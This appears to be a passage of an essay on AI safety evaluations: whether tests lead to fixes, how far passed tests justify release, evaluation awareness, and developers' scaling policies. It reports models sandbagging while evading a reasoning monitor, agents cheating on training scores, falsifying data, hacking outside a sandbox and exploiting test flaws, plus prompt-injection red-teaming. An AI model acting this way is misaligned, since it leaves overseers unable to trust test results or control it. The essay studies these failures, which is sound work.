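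Money also can't quickly produce more researchers. Berger and Oehlsen describe a severe shortage of talent in AI safety, and someone who spends a week building a test can't spend it on a training method. But it is hard to say how many evaluators would otherwise be working on fixes, since some might be improving an AI company's products or working in another field. Several of Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute, but mostly from its alignment team, so their move doesn't show that testers readily switch to fixes. The institute is best known for testing, but its alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the fund for research on mitigations, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

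### Substitutes or complements

Even where tests and fixes compete for money, paying for a test may make the fixes more valuable. Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes an extra unit of the other more useful, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if it makes the extra unit less useful, as with butter and margarine. If tests and fixes are substitutes, a funder loses little by concentrating on whichever is cheaper, but if they are complements, neglecting either one wastes some of the money spent on the other.

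In the earlier worked example, the test and the fix were substitutes. From a baseline of −11 for an untested release, the test that the developer obeyed added 16 and the fix added 10.5, but both together added only 18.5, so the fix added only 2.5 once the test was in place. This is because both protect against the same dangerous models, and a model that the test has caught doesn't also need fixing to keep it from being released.

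In that example the fix was ready to use, and everybody knew that it worked. Researchers usually have a pile of ideas and don't know which is any good. Suppose they have ten candidate fixes, and only one of them halves the chance of danger, from 0.1 to 0.05, while the others do nothing. Without a test they pick one at random, which brings the average chance of danger down to 0.095. Releasing the model is then worth

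0.905 × 10 − 0.095 × 200 = −9.95,

a gain of only 1.05. With a test good enough to identify the working fix, the gain is the full 10.5. The developer in this case never holds back a model, so the test by itself is worth nothing. Together they are worth ten times as much as the fix alone, which makes them strong complements.

A test can therefore be useful even at a company that would never delay a release because of it, as long as the company adopts the fix that the test identified. That is easier to ask for than a delay, although a company may still refuse if the fix is expensive or makes its product worse.

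Berger and Oehlsen, describing their own funding, put evaluations under "visibility" and methods for making models safer under "safeguards". They say safeguards are needed to reduce the risks that evaluations identify. This division is sensible, but it doesn't show that the tests they pay for lead to better safeguards. Cases where people used a test to bring about a fix are more helpful for judging that.

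### Tests that led to fixes

An early case comes from facial analysis, with older and much simpler AI than the models in this dispute. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Using pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries, it found that systems made by Microsoft, IBM and Megvii did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to see what the companies had done about it.

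All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Megvii and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Their error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%, similar to the audited companies' original rates.

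The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that publishing the results with the companies' names got the systems fixed. Companies weren't assigned to the audit at random, and Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores to show whether they were improving too. The companies also had an easy decision, because recognising more customers correctly makes a product better, whereas a developer whose model is good at designing weapons may have to make it less useful to some paying customers. Still, three large companies changed their products after a test they hadn't asked for, even though the auditors had no power to block a sale.

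In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI used tests to measure whether a safety method worked. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read written rules against covert behaviour and reason about them before acting. Covert behaviour included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers then tried the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 scenarios, chosen to be unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

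Taken at face value, this is about a thirtyfold improvement, and without the evaluations nobody would have known whether the training worked. But the models' written reasoning often included statements that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that it caused part of the drop. A funder who had paid for the training method would now want to pay for a better test, because it can't tell how much of the method's success will carry over to ordinary use.

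The most direct evidence that testing and fixing are complements comes from Anthropic, in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for fixes to ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, flattery of the user's mistaken beliefs, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again.

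The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A method that raised the model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 was perfect, had closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one benchmark per failure from the agents to check whether the improvement extended beyond the tests the agents were working on.

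Anthropic's summary of the work reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

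Two findings matter for how a funder should divide its money. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so adding more benchmarks made the same research effort more productive. An agent also cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If trying out fixes becomes this cheap, good tests may become the expensive part of the work. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, agents to search for promising methods, and people to refine what the agents find.

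Cheap research of this sort needs tests that are hard to cheat. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating. In most of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score through random variation, and in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. A monitoring system flagged these attempts, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from them. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

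Another experiment used a model closer to those that companies sell. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the main study because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models can make other models safe, although it has published the code so that others can check.

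Neither experiment helps with a failure that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with nothing to work towards. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Partly for this reason, Resolution is pursuing theoretical research instead. Its founders argue that such research has more ways of checking whether an answer is right than research that tries to raise a score. If the hardest alignment problems need that kind of theory, paying for more benchmarks won't do much to solve them.

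The grants that started the argument also paid for a different kind of test from the ones behind these successes. The facial analysis audit, the study of covert behaviour and the Anthropic experiments each measured a specific fault that somebody then tried to repair. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call paid for tests of competence and excluded tests of alignment. Learning that an agent can do a software engineer's job gives a researcher little idea of how to make the agent honest. Capability tests do play some part in research on fixes. Chen and colleagues used them to reject methods that made a model worse at everything else, but they used three well-known benchmarks that already existed. A funder who shared Barnes's worry could therefore address it without spending less on testing, by paying for more tests of the faults that researchers are trying to fix.

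## Whether a passed test shows that a model is safe to release

A researcher comparing two fixes only needs a test that shows which one works better, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to predict from a limited set of tasks what the model will do, or help people do, once the public can use it.

The word "pass" is confusing here because a model passes a test for a dangerous ability by failing at the tasks. A high score is evidence that the model has the ability.

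### From failed tasks to a release

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the reasoning behind the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its evaluators first work out how that could happen. For instance, the amateur might ask the model why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The evaluators can't test this with a real weapon, so they write questions about mistakes in ordinary experiments, which the paper calls proxy tasks. They then try to get the model to answer them. If it answers well, the developer has to act, perhaps by holding the model back until the risk has been dealt with. If it answers badly, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

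That inference goes beyond the results, partly because it assumes that the tasks represent the threat. This holds only if the evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, and if a model that fails the proxy task is also unable to do the dangerous one. If the amateur could succeed by some route that needs no troubleshooting, a bad score on troubleshooting is weak evidence that the model is safe.

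Concluding that a model is safe because it passed a test also assumes that the testers drew out its abilities well enough. When the worry is misuse, testers can gain an advantage over criminals by using a version of the model with no safety training, while the public gets a monitored version that refuses some requests. When the worry is what the model might do on its own, testers have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, not just draw out more than a human user could. Barnett and Thiergart couldn't see how anyone would show that testers had done this.

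The model must also have tried its best on the test. A model that deliberately did badly, which is called sandbagging, would look harmless because it hid its abilities.

Lastly, the model must stay below the danger threshold even when people use tools developed after the test. People keep finding better prompts, software and training methods for existing models, so a model that fails a task in September may be able to do it by December. Barnett and Thiergart treat both sandbagging and untried improvements as ways for elicitation to fail, but the two need different remedies. A developer can deal with new tools by testing again, but a model that sandbagged the first test may also sandbag the second.

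Small doubts about each assumption add up. In the earlier worked example, releasing the models that passed was better than withholding everything only if the test caught more than 55% of dangerous models. Suppose each of the four assumptions holds for 85% of dangerous models, independently of the others. The test then catches

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 52%

of them, which is slightly too few. At 90% each it would catch about 66%, which is enough. Real doubts are unlikely to be independent, since a very capable model might both sandbag well and benefit a lot from new tools, but a developer could be fairly confident about every step and still have a test that is too weak to rely on.

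Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify them to outside experts. They think development should stop if the justification is inadequate. With enough help from specialists, they think, developers may be able to justify their assumptions about human misuse. They are much more pessimistic about justifying assumptions about models that act on their own, because these models may find ways to cause harm that no human evaluator considered. They would still run the tests when the assumptions are weak, because the results are useful, but wouldn't let a developer cite the results as proof of safety.

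### How many attempts are enough

Language models don't give the same answer every time, so a result also depends on how often testers try. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A user who can recognise a good answer gets the same benefit from trying again. Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it thought someone could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher fairly easily.

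Now suppose the model fails all ten times. The highest success rate *p* that this result leaves open, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 26%.

A model that could do a task a quarter of the time might fail ten times in a row by chance. To bring the upper limit on a model's plausible success rate down to 1%, testers would need to see about 300 failures in a row.

Detecting rare behaviour takes even more runs. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research gave it a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. But extra runs only reduce the error that comes from chance. They don't help if the task is unlike the threat or the model holds back every time.

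### What the companies reported in 2025

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compared the companies' conclusions with their published results in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the companies rarely explained why their results meant a model was safe, even when the scores were high.

OpenAI's o3, for example, did so well on one biology test that OpenAI said models were getting close to the top score. On three others it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so had not crossed its threshold. Stein-Perlman thought these results certainly didn't rule out a dangerous ability, and OpenAI hadn't said what result would have changed its mind.

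Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, and repeatedly pointed out that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities, so Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

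Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results. He thought they were low enough to suggest that its models were safe in that respect, though the company hadn't stated a threshold for cybersecurity either.

He also thought the companies were underestimating their models through poor elicitation. Testers sometimes left out an important tool, or counted it as a failure when the model had only given up early or misformatted its answer. Users can fix such problems. In three of his cases, a different method gave a very different score.

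| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of Meta's cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research ability | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | Google DeepMind rescored it to allow several attempts |
| Part of a research benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic got the lower score and METR the higher one |

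Stein-Perlman said he had cherry-picked his examples of bad elicitation because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show how large the error can be but not how often it occurs. Anthropic also warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, although it didn't say why. Even after the correction, Stein-Perlman thought Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, although Meta's tests couldn't support that conclusion.

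Two more systematic studies found similar gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) read 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of information that a reader would need to interpret the results, and the average was 0.86. Scores were highest for the limits of the tests (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They were much lower for the access and resources that testers had (0.35), and lowest for how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Only 12 of the 20 reports mentioned any of the assumptions behind the evaluation, which Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to justify, and none covered them thoroughly.

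The scores measure disclosure, so a report could score well by thoroughly describing a poor test. They also varied a lot even within one company. Average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company knew how to write a fuller report but didn't always do so.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist McCaslin had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of them judged the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also asked the companies' safety teams for comments. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven,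 which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation fully, and saying what result would prove the conclusion wrong.

The companies published these reports before the checklist existed, so they can't be blamed for not following it. Reed and colleagues also picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report was probably worse.

Two of their examples show how much a missing detail can matter. When they added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart, it showed Gemini 2.5 Pro beating the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matching them on the rest, although the humans had taken a harder version of one of the six. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on a virology test, but it had asked the models to pick only one correct answer. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%,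 an improvement that the easier version had not shown.

### Whether the 2026 system cards are better

OpenAI's system card for Astra addresses several of these complaints. For each of its main biology tests, OpenAI gives a threshold, its source and Astra's score. It also gives a second score that counts refusals as correct answers, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and these refusals could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

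| Test | Threshold, based on experts | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that comes from lab experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment changed the outcome of the third test. Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It said this was a precaution.

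OpenAI had to make a harder argument to show that Astra was below its higher threshold, Critical. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human help. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four current tests, so OpenAI decided that it hadn't reached Critical. One test asks the model to predict how changes to a well-studied human protein affect the protein's function. Astra scored 0.40, and the cutoff was 0.60.

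Readers can now see what score would have counted against OpenAI's conclusion, which they couldn't do with the o3 report. But OpenAI says these thresholds were difficult to set. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and describes its approach as preliminary. The link between predicting protein behaviour and helping to design a pathogen is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI calls its evaluations in general a "lower bound" on what the model can do.

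OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in an older protein test, in which the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target without being told how many would. Some versions from partway through training worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained the words "single true". OpenAI has retired the test.

Anthropic relied more on comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September. The company said the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. It ruled out help with new weapons because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out the ability in that model. This is a better explanation than the one for Sonnet 4 because Anthropic says that particular weaknesses keep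 the model from replacing scarce human experts.

Anthropic had used this kind of comparison before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that Anthropic had rated Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Such comparisons save work and are reasonable if the first assessment was right, but any mistake in it carries over to the assessment of every later model.

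When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It said it had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The change is small, but Opus 5's assessment had relied on the earlier rating, which the company soon thought too favourable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, raised another problem with comparisons in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). He noticed that Anthropic had skipped some manual tests of Opus 4.8 because the stronger Claude Mythos already existed. He thought this was understandable but a bad habit. If a developer withholds one model as too dangerous, it can't call a second model safe on the grounds that it is weaker than the first. He didn't think this had happened with Opus 4.8, since in his view only Mythos's hacking ability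 had been the obstacle to its release, but he wanted people to watch for it.

Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic had changed the threshold. Its policy used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors" with new biological or chemical weapons. It now covers models that can substitute for scarce human expertise, which is harder to do. He argued that a shortage of leading scientists is only one of many obstacles to making such a weapon, so a model could remove others and still fall below the new threshold. The reasons Anthropic later gave for Opus 5.5 depend on this wording. Readers comparing scores across system cards therefore also have to check whether the threshold has changed.

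### Tests that have become too easy

A test can rule out an ability only if a dangerous model would score noticeably higher on it than a safe one. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can no longer rule out that ability.

OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests for this reason before assessing Astra, and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table. Even a newer benchmark for exploiting known flaws in web browsers was too easy, since Astra scored 100% at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different one.

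Easy tests did little harm in this case, because OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity rather than trying to rule anything out. It also had better evidence than the benchmark. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a real browser, without offering any ideas of their own. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. A test like that is slow and expensive, and somebody has to report the flaws to the browser's makers afterwards, but it requires much less guesswork than exam questions.

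Saturation is more serious when the developer says that a model is below a threshold. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's tests of whether its models can work autonomously were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes". The same complaint would be a little unfair to the later card for Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic said that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that internal measures of progress didn't show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. Measuring the pace of development addresses the concern more directly than a benchmark score does, but it is harder for outsiders to check and can detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

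METR (2026), an outside evaluator, examined the same question of whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, including one in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify that the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It didn't try to assess the model's alignment.

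Readers could easily miss those limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentioned METR's testing immediately before announcing that the model had the best results so far on the company's own alignment audit. Anthropic didn't claim that METR had checked the audit, and it said its alignment testing "still has limits". But somebody skimming the announcement might well assume that outside experts had found the model well behaved.

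### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test result misleading. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, which would make a model look more capable than it is. For a release decision, the bigger danger is that a model behaves well or hides an ability because it thinks it is being tested.

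OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide an ability by telling it to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used a monitor, another AI system that reads the model's written reasoning, to look for signs that Astra was doing badly on purpose. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of the deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all of the deliberate wrong answers from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

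Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that if it sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens any conclusion based on low scores, including the one about new biological threats. Counting refusals as correct answers solves only part of the problem, since a model can also give a wrong answer on purpose.

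Models are often aware that they are being tested when evaluators study their behaviour. Apollo had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. At the model's highest effort setting, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because the testing was so short.

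Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. The company had found only modest effects on behaviour so far. In a November LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators examine the model's internals as well as its output, and a judge model scores how far awareness of a test affected the tested model's behaviour. The score was high enough to connect this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

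That doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, alarming as it sounds, since a model that suspects a test might make a different harmless choice. According to cheema, the problem is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic wants its models to behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested. If they did, awareness wouldn't matter, so readers most need to know the size of the effect.

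OpenAI made some progress on measuring how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. It took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to its coding tool and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next step, while another model simulated the computer's responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the older model. Astra also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

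This is better evidence than a contrived scenario, because the tasks came from ordinary work. It is still limited, because Astra may have recognised some tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that this reasoning was shorter than the previous model's and often left out the evidence a monitor needs.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make a bad result harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it appeared to have internet access. The model attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, but the institute couldn't yet tell whether this affected its behaviour. The result is much less worrying if the model attacks only when it correctly believes that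 nothing is real. But in real incidents, models from other developers have taken such actions after wrongly saying that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

People had already been arguing about how to interpret alarming behaviour in tests. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that in July 2025 the institute criticised many tests for scheming as anecdotal and lacking control conditions. Researchers on the well-known blackmail study had repeatedly closed off a model's harmless options to see what it would do. They defended this as a way to discover what a model can do, and said they had been clear that it didn't represent normal use. Like Leicht, José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, wanted researchers to find out how likely the behaviour is. He told Transformer that they should also ask what makes it more likely. Developers need the same information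 about a good result. In one test, Astra never attacked a decoy system, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of the hardest cases. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score covered only two decoys in unusually difficult hacking exercises.

### The developers' wider judgement

Developers can reply that they don't rely on passed tests alone. OpenAI released Astra after concluding that it had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It argued that its safeguards were good enough, not that the model was incapable of dangerous tasks. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, separate systems that watch for misuse, and a monitor that can intervene when the model itself misbehaves. The company's Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on these safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision.

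This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a release depends on a single score, but developers still have to infer from tests whether the protections work. The security company Gray Swan, for example, tried 1,810 attacks that hide harmful instructions in the material an agent reads. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated that attackers would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the previous model. Gray Swan was right to allow repeated attempts, since real attackers will make them. But the estimate may not hold if they think of an attack that wasn't among the 1,810.

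A wider judgement can also take account of things that no test was designed to find, as when Anthropic raised its risk rating after the incidents. But outsiders can't fully check such a judgement. OpenAI, for example, published only a summary of its safeguards report, leaving out details that might help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers then have to trust the company on the most important part of its argument.

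The evaluators don't claim that a passed test shows a model is safe. Alfour quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe. The institute also warned that its alignment tests of Astra covered only a small range of bad behaviour and might have missed other kinds.

Mowshowitz, a critic of the tests, thought in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had been right to release the model with the protections it chose. But he thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers by the time of Opus 5.

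## What obliges a developer to act on a bad result

A rule can require a developer to test its models, publish the results, or act when the results are bad. Only a duty to act makes release depend on the results. A company that just has to test and publish could find that its model helps people make weapons, report this accurately in a system card, and release the model the same day without breaking the rule.

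Most of the laws Alfour's commenters listed are about testing and publishing. The most detailed promises to act are in policies the companies wrote for themselves.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic used to make the strongest promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes that policy as a commitment to pause. The commitment applied regardless of what Anthropic's competitors were doing.

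Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, ended that. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, commits the company to a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

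Anthropic's policy promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy promises no delay in a close race where one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

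The policy still contains some duties that don't depend on competitors. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including systems that block dangerous answers. It no longer promises to stop if the protections turn out not to be enough.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It also argued that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the protections the old policy implied might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report on protecting models from theft, for example, had described security against the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels as easy to meet.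 It said this would have defeated the purpose, and preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

The people who judge the results also work for the company. Under the July policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report every three to six months and make the final decision on any release plans that follow from it. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, they need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The policy requires an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish criticism, but they don't have to finish before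 the board considers the report. A separate outside check, about once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so the company could pass it after making a bad decision.

OpenAI's policy looks firmer. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified them. As with Astra, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

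OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it lets the company decide how sure it has to be that they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when the policy came out, concluded that without a required level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The 2025 framework also has a clause about competitors, which Fortune (2025) reported as one of the main points of criticism. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

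Suppose a careless company releases a model that creates a 4% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each similar model released after it adds half a percentage point. Six more companies can each truthfully say that their model adds little, but if all six release, the chance rises to 7%. This is a reason to distrust a company that justifies a release by pointing to what competitors have done, since every company can make the same argument. But if only one of the six held back, the chance would still be 6.5%, so Anthropic is right that one company's restraint achieves little in such a case. All six would have to hold back to keep the chance at 4%, and a voluntary policy can't make them do that.

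Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels." Under the September 2025 version, the company may release a model that has reached one of these levels only after an internal body decides that the argument for its safety is adequate. In the previous version, from February 2025, the company warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

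### How thresholds change

A developer can also change the threshold without breaking its promise. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stronger protections for a model that succeeded at a set of autonomous tasks. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger protections. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind wasn't dangerous enough to need them.

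The same revision extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led its staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) also admitted it finished one round three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation. It judged that these lapses posed very little risk.

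In May 2025, the month Anthropic first switched on its stronger "ASL-3" protections, it narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model made little difference. That may well be correct, but the company was also relaxing the standard just as it had to meet it.

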